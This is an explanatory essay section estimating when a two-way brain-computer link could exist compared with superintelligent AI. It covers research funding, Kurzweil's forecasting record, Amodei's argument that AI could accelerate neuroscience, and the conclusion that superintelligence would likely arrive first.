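A two-way link would need a new device. Neuralink took about ten and a half years from its founding to get permission for a pivotal trial. If another company started work on a two-way link in January 2027 and took equally long, it would get permission in mid-2037. The middle schedule would then run to about the end of 2050, 24 years after the work started. Even this assumes that the company can discover how to write knowledge into a brain as quickly as Neuralink engineered a device based on decades of earlier research.

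### Whether more money would help

The US National Institutes of Health funds the BRAIN Initiative, a program to develop tools for recording and changing brain activity. Its budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. The European Union's Human Brain Project cost about €607 million over ten years.

Private investment in BCIs is larger but still modest. By the end of 2025, Neuralink had raised about $1.3 billion, Synchron about $345 million and Precision Neuroscience about $155 million. Merge Labs' first major round brings the total to about $2 billion. Large technology companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, or about $80 million an hour. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the BRAIN Initiative's 2025 budget in four hours and the four BCI companies' total funding in about a day.

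The comparison exaggerates the difference in research effort, because most of the capital spending pays for buildings and chips. The National Institutes of Health also spends more than $10 billion a year on neuroscience as a whole, although much of that goes to studying diseases. Still, the AI industry could easily afford a far larger program. If a two-way link needed 10,000 researchers for 15 years, at $300,000 per researcher per year, it would cost $45 billion, or a little over three weeks of that capital spending.

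A two-way link between a brain and an AI would be harder to plan than the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years and about $3 billion. When that project began in 1990, scientists already knew how to read DNA and needed to do it faster and more cheaply. For a two-way link, researchers would first have to learn how to stimulate chosen neurons safely for years and how to write a new idea into a particular person's brain. Extra money would help most with safe stimulation, because several teams could develop competing devices in parallel. Writing ideas into a brain is a basic scientific problem, and nobody knows how many experiments it will take.

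### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil's dates for brain links are much earlier than those in these schedules, and he cites his past accuracy as a reason to trust him. In a 2010 essay, he graded the 147 predictions for 2009 that he counted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86 percent in total.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, organized an independent check of the same forecasts in 2013. He split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. About 42 percent of the grades were "true" or "weakly true". In 2020 he did the same with the book's predictions for 2019, and the figure fell to about 24 percent.

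Some of the gap comes from how generously graders treat predictions that came true late or only in part. Volunteers can be too harsh, but a forecaster grading himself has a reason to be generous. Timing also matters a lot to anyone who hopes to merge with AI before it surpasses them. Kurzweil expected that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to computers, but most people still type.

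His overall score is a poor guide to merging, because his predictions about AI have fared much better than his predictions about the brain. In his 1999 book, he expected human-level AI around 2029, which seemed absurd to many experts then but now looks reasonable. He also predicted that engineers would have perfected high-bandwidth connections to the brain by 2029. About three years before that date, the best implants let paralyzed people move a cursor or produce speech.

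### Superintelligent AI as a neuroscientist

Kurzweil could reply that these schedules assume humans will do all the work. If superintelligent AI arrives around 2030, it could do decades of neuroscience research in a few years. Dario Amodei makes the best case for this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

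Amodei argues that a few discoveries drive much of biology's progress, and that people often make them later than they could have. Scientists first noticed the bacterial DNA sequences now called CRISPR in the 1980s, but took about another 25 years to realize that the system these sequences belong to could be used to edit genes. If there had been more top scientists, someone might have made the connection sooner.

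He also lists five things that limit how much intelligence can speed up research:

- The outside world has its own speed, so cells and animals still take time to grow.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and their own unwillingness to change.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

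Amodei expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments. But he thinks copying minds into computers is probably outside his 5-to-10-year window.

AI has already made some parts of neuroscience easier. In a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists pairs of research abstracts, one real and one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81 percent of the time and the neuroscientists 63 percent. Models that predict results this well could help researchers choose which experiments to run, although picking between two abstracts is much easier than proposing a discovery.

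In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained an AI model on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. The model then needed relatively little recording from a new mouse to predict how its neurons would respond to videos. A similar method could shorten the training that each implant user needs. AI has also made speech decoders more accurate and the proofreading of brain maps faster.

| Work | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
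|---|---|---|
| Mapping brains | Tracing neurons through images | Preparing and imaging tissue |
| Reading signals | Training the decoder | Recording from people |
| Building implants | Design and simulation | Manufacturing and animal tests |
| Testing in people | Recruitment, paperwork and analysis | Surgery and waiting for late harms |

AI research at Anthropic has so far sped up only about twofold, even though a computer can often check a result within minutes. The Indian Express reports that much of this speedup came from people using AI as a research assistant. A superintelligence would speed up research far more, but it would still have to wait for the results of animal experiments, such as those in which a mouse learns a maze.

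Clinical trials can go much faster than usual. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine went from its first human tests to emergency authorization in the United States in under eight months. So many people were catching the disease that a trial of about 43,000 volunteers quickly showed whether the vaccine worked. An implant trial could show just as quickly that a link worked, but not whether the electrodes would still be safe after ten years, which a person who wants to stay merged needs to know.

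New technology also takes time to spread. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50 percent chance that once AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, it would take less than ten years for it to actually do half of them. Hospitals and regulators could be among the slower to change.

### Which would come first

If AI sped up every step tenfold, the 24-year schedule for a two-way link would take 2.4 years. A more cautious estimate is that AI would cut the ten and a half years of development to one year but could not shorten human testing beyond the fast schedule, so the link would take seven and a half years. If superintelligence arrived in early 2028, healthy people could have the link in mid-2030 on the first estimate and in mid-2035 on the second.

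In both cases superintelligence comes first. During an intelligence explosion, even two and a half years could be a very long time. In October 2025, the median estimate of Metaculus forecasters was that a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, would arrive 22 months after the first weakly general AI. Their range was wide, with a 25 percent chance that the gap would be less than about five months. A link that arrived after superintelligence could not help people keep up during the explosion.

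The two technologies could arrive together if AI takes much longer than recent forecasts suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast is 2050, close to the end of the 24-year schedule. Governments could also hold AI back long enough for this to happen, but a pause of only a year or two would do little to help merging.

Some people might skip the trials. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy, who had put some of the first BCI electrodes into patients in the 1990s, paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in his own healthy brain. He had trouble speaking after the operation, and surgeons removed much of the hardware within months. Others might take the same risk if they believed AI was about to surpass them, but a two-way link would have to exist first.

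If superintelligent AI has to invent the link, merging cannot protect people before the link exists, so they would need another way to make sure the AI was safe.
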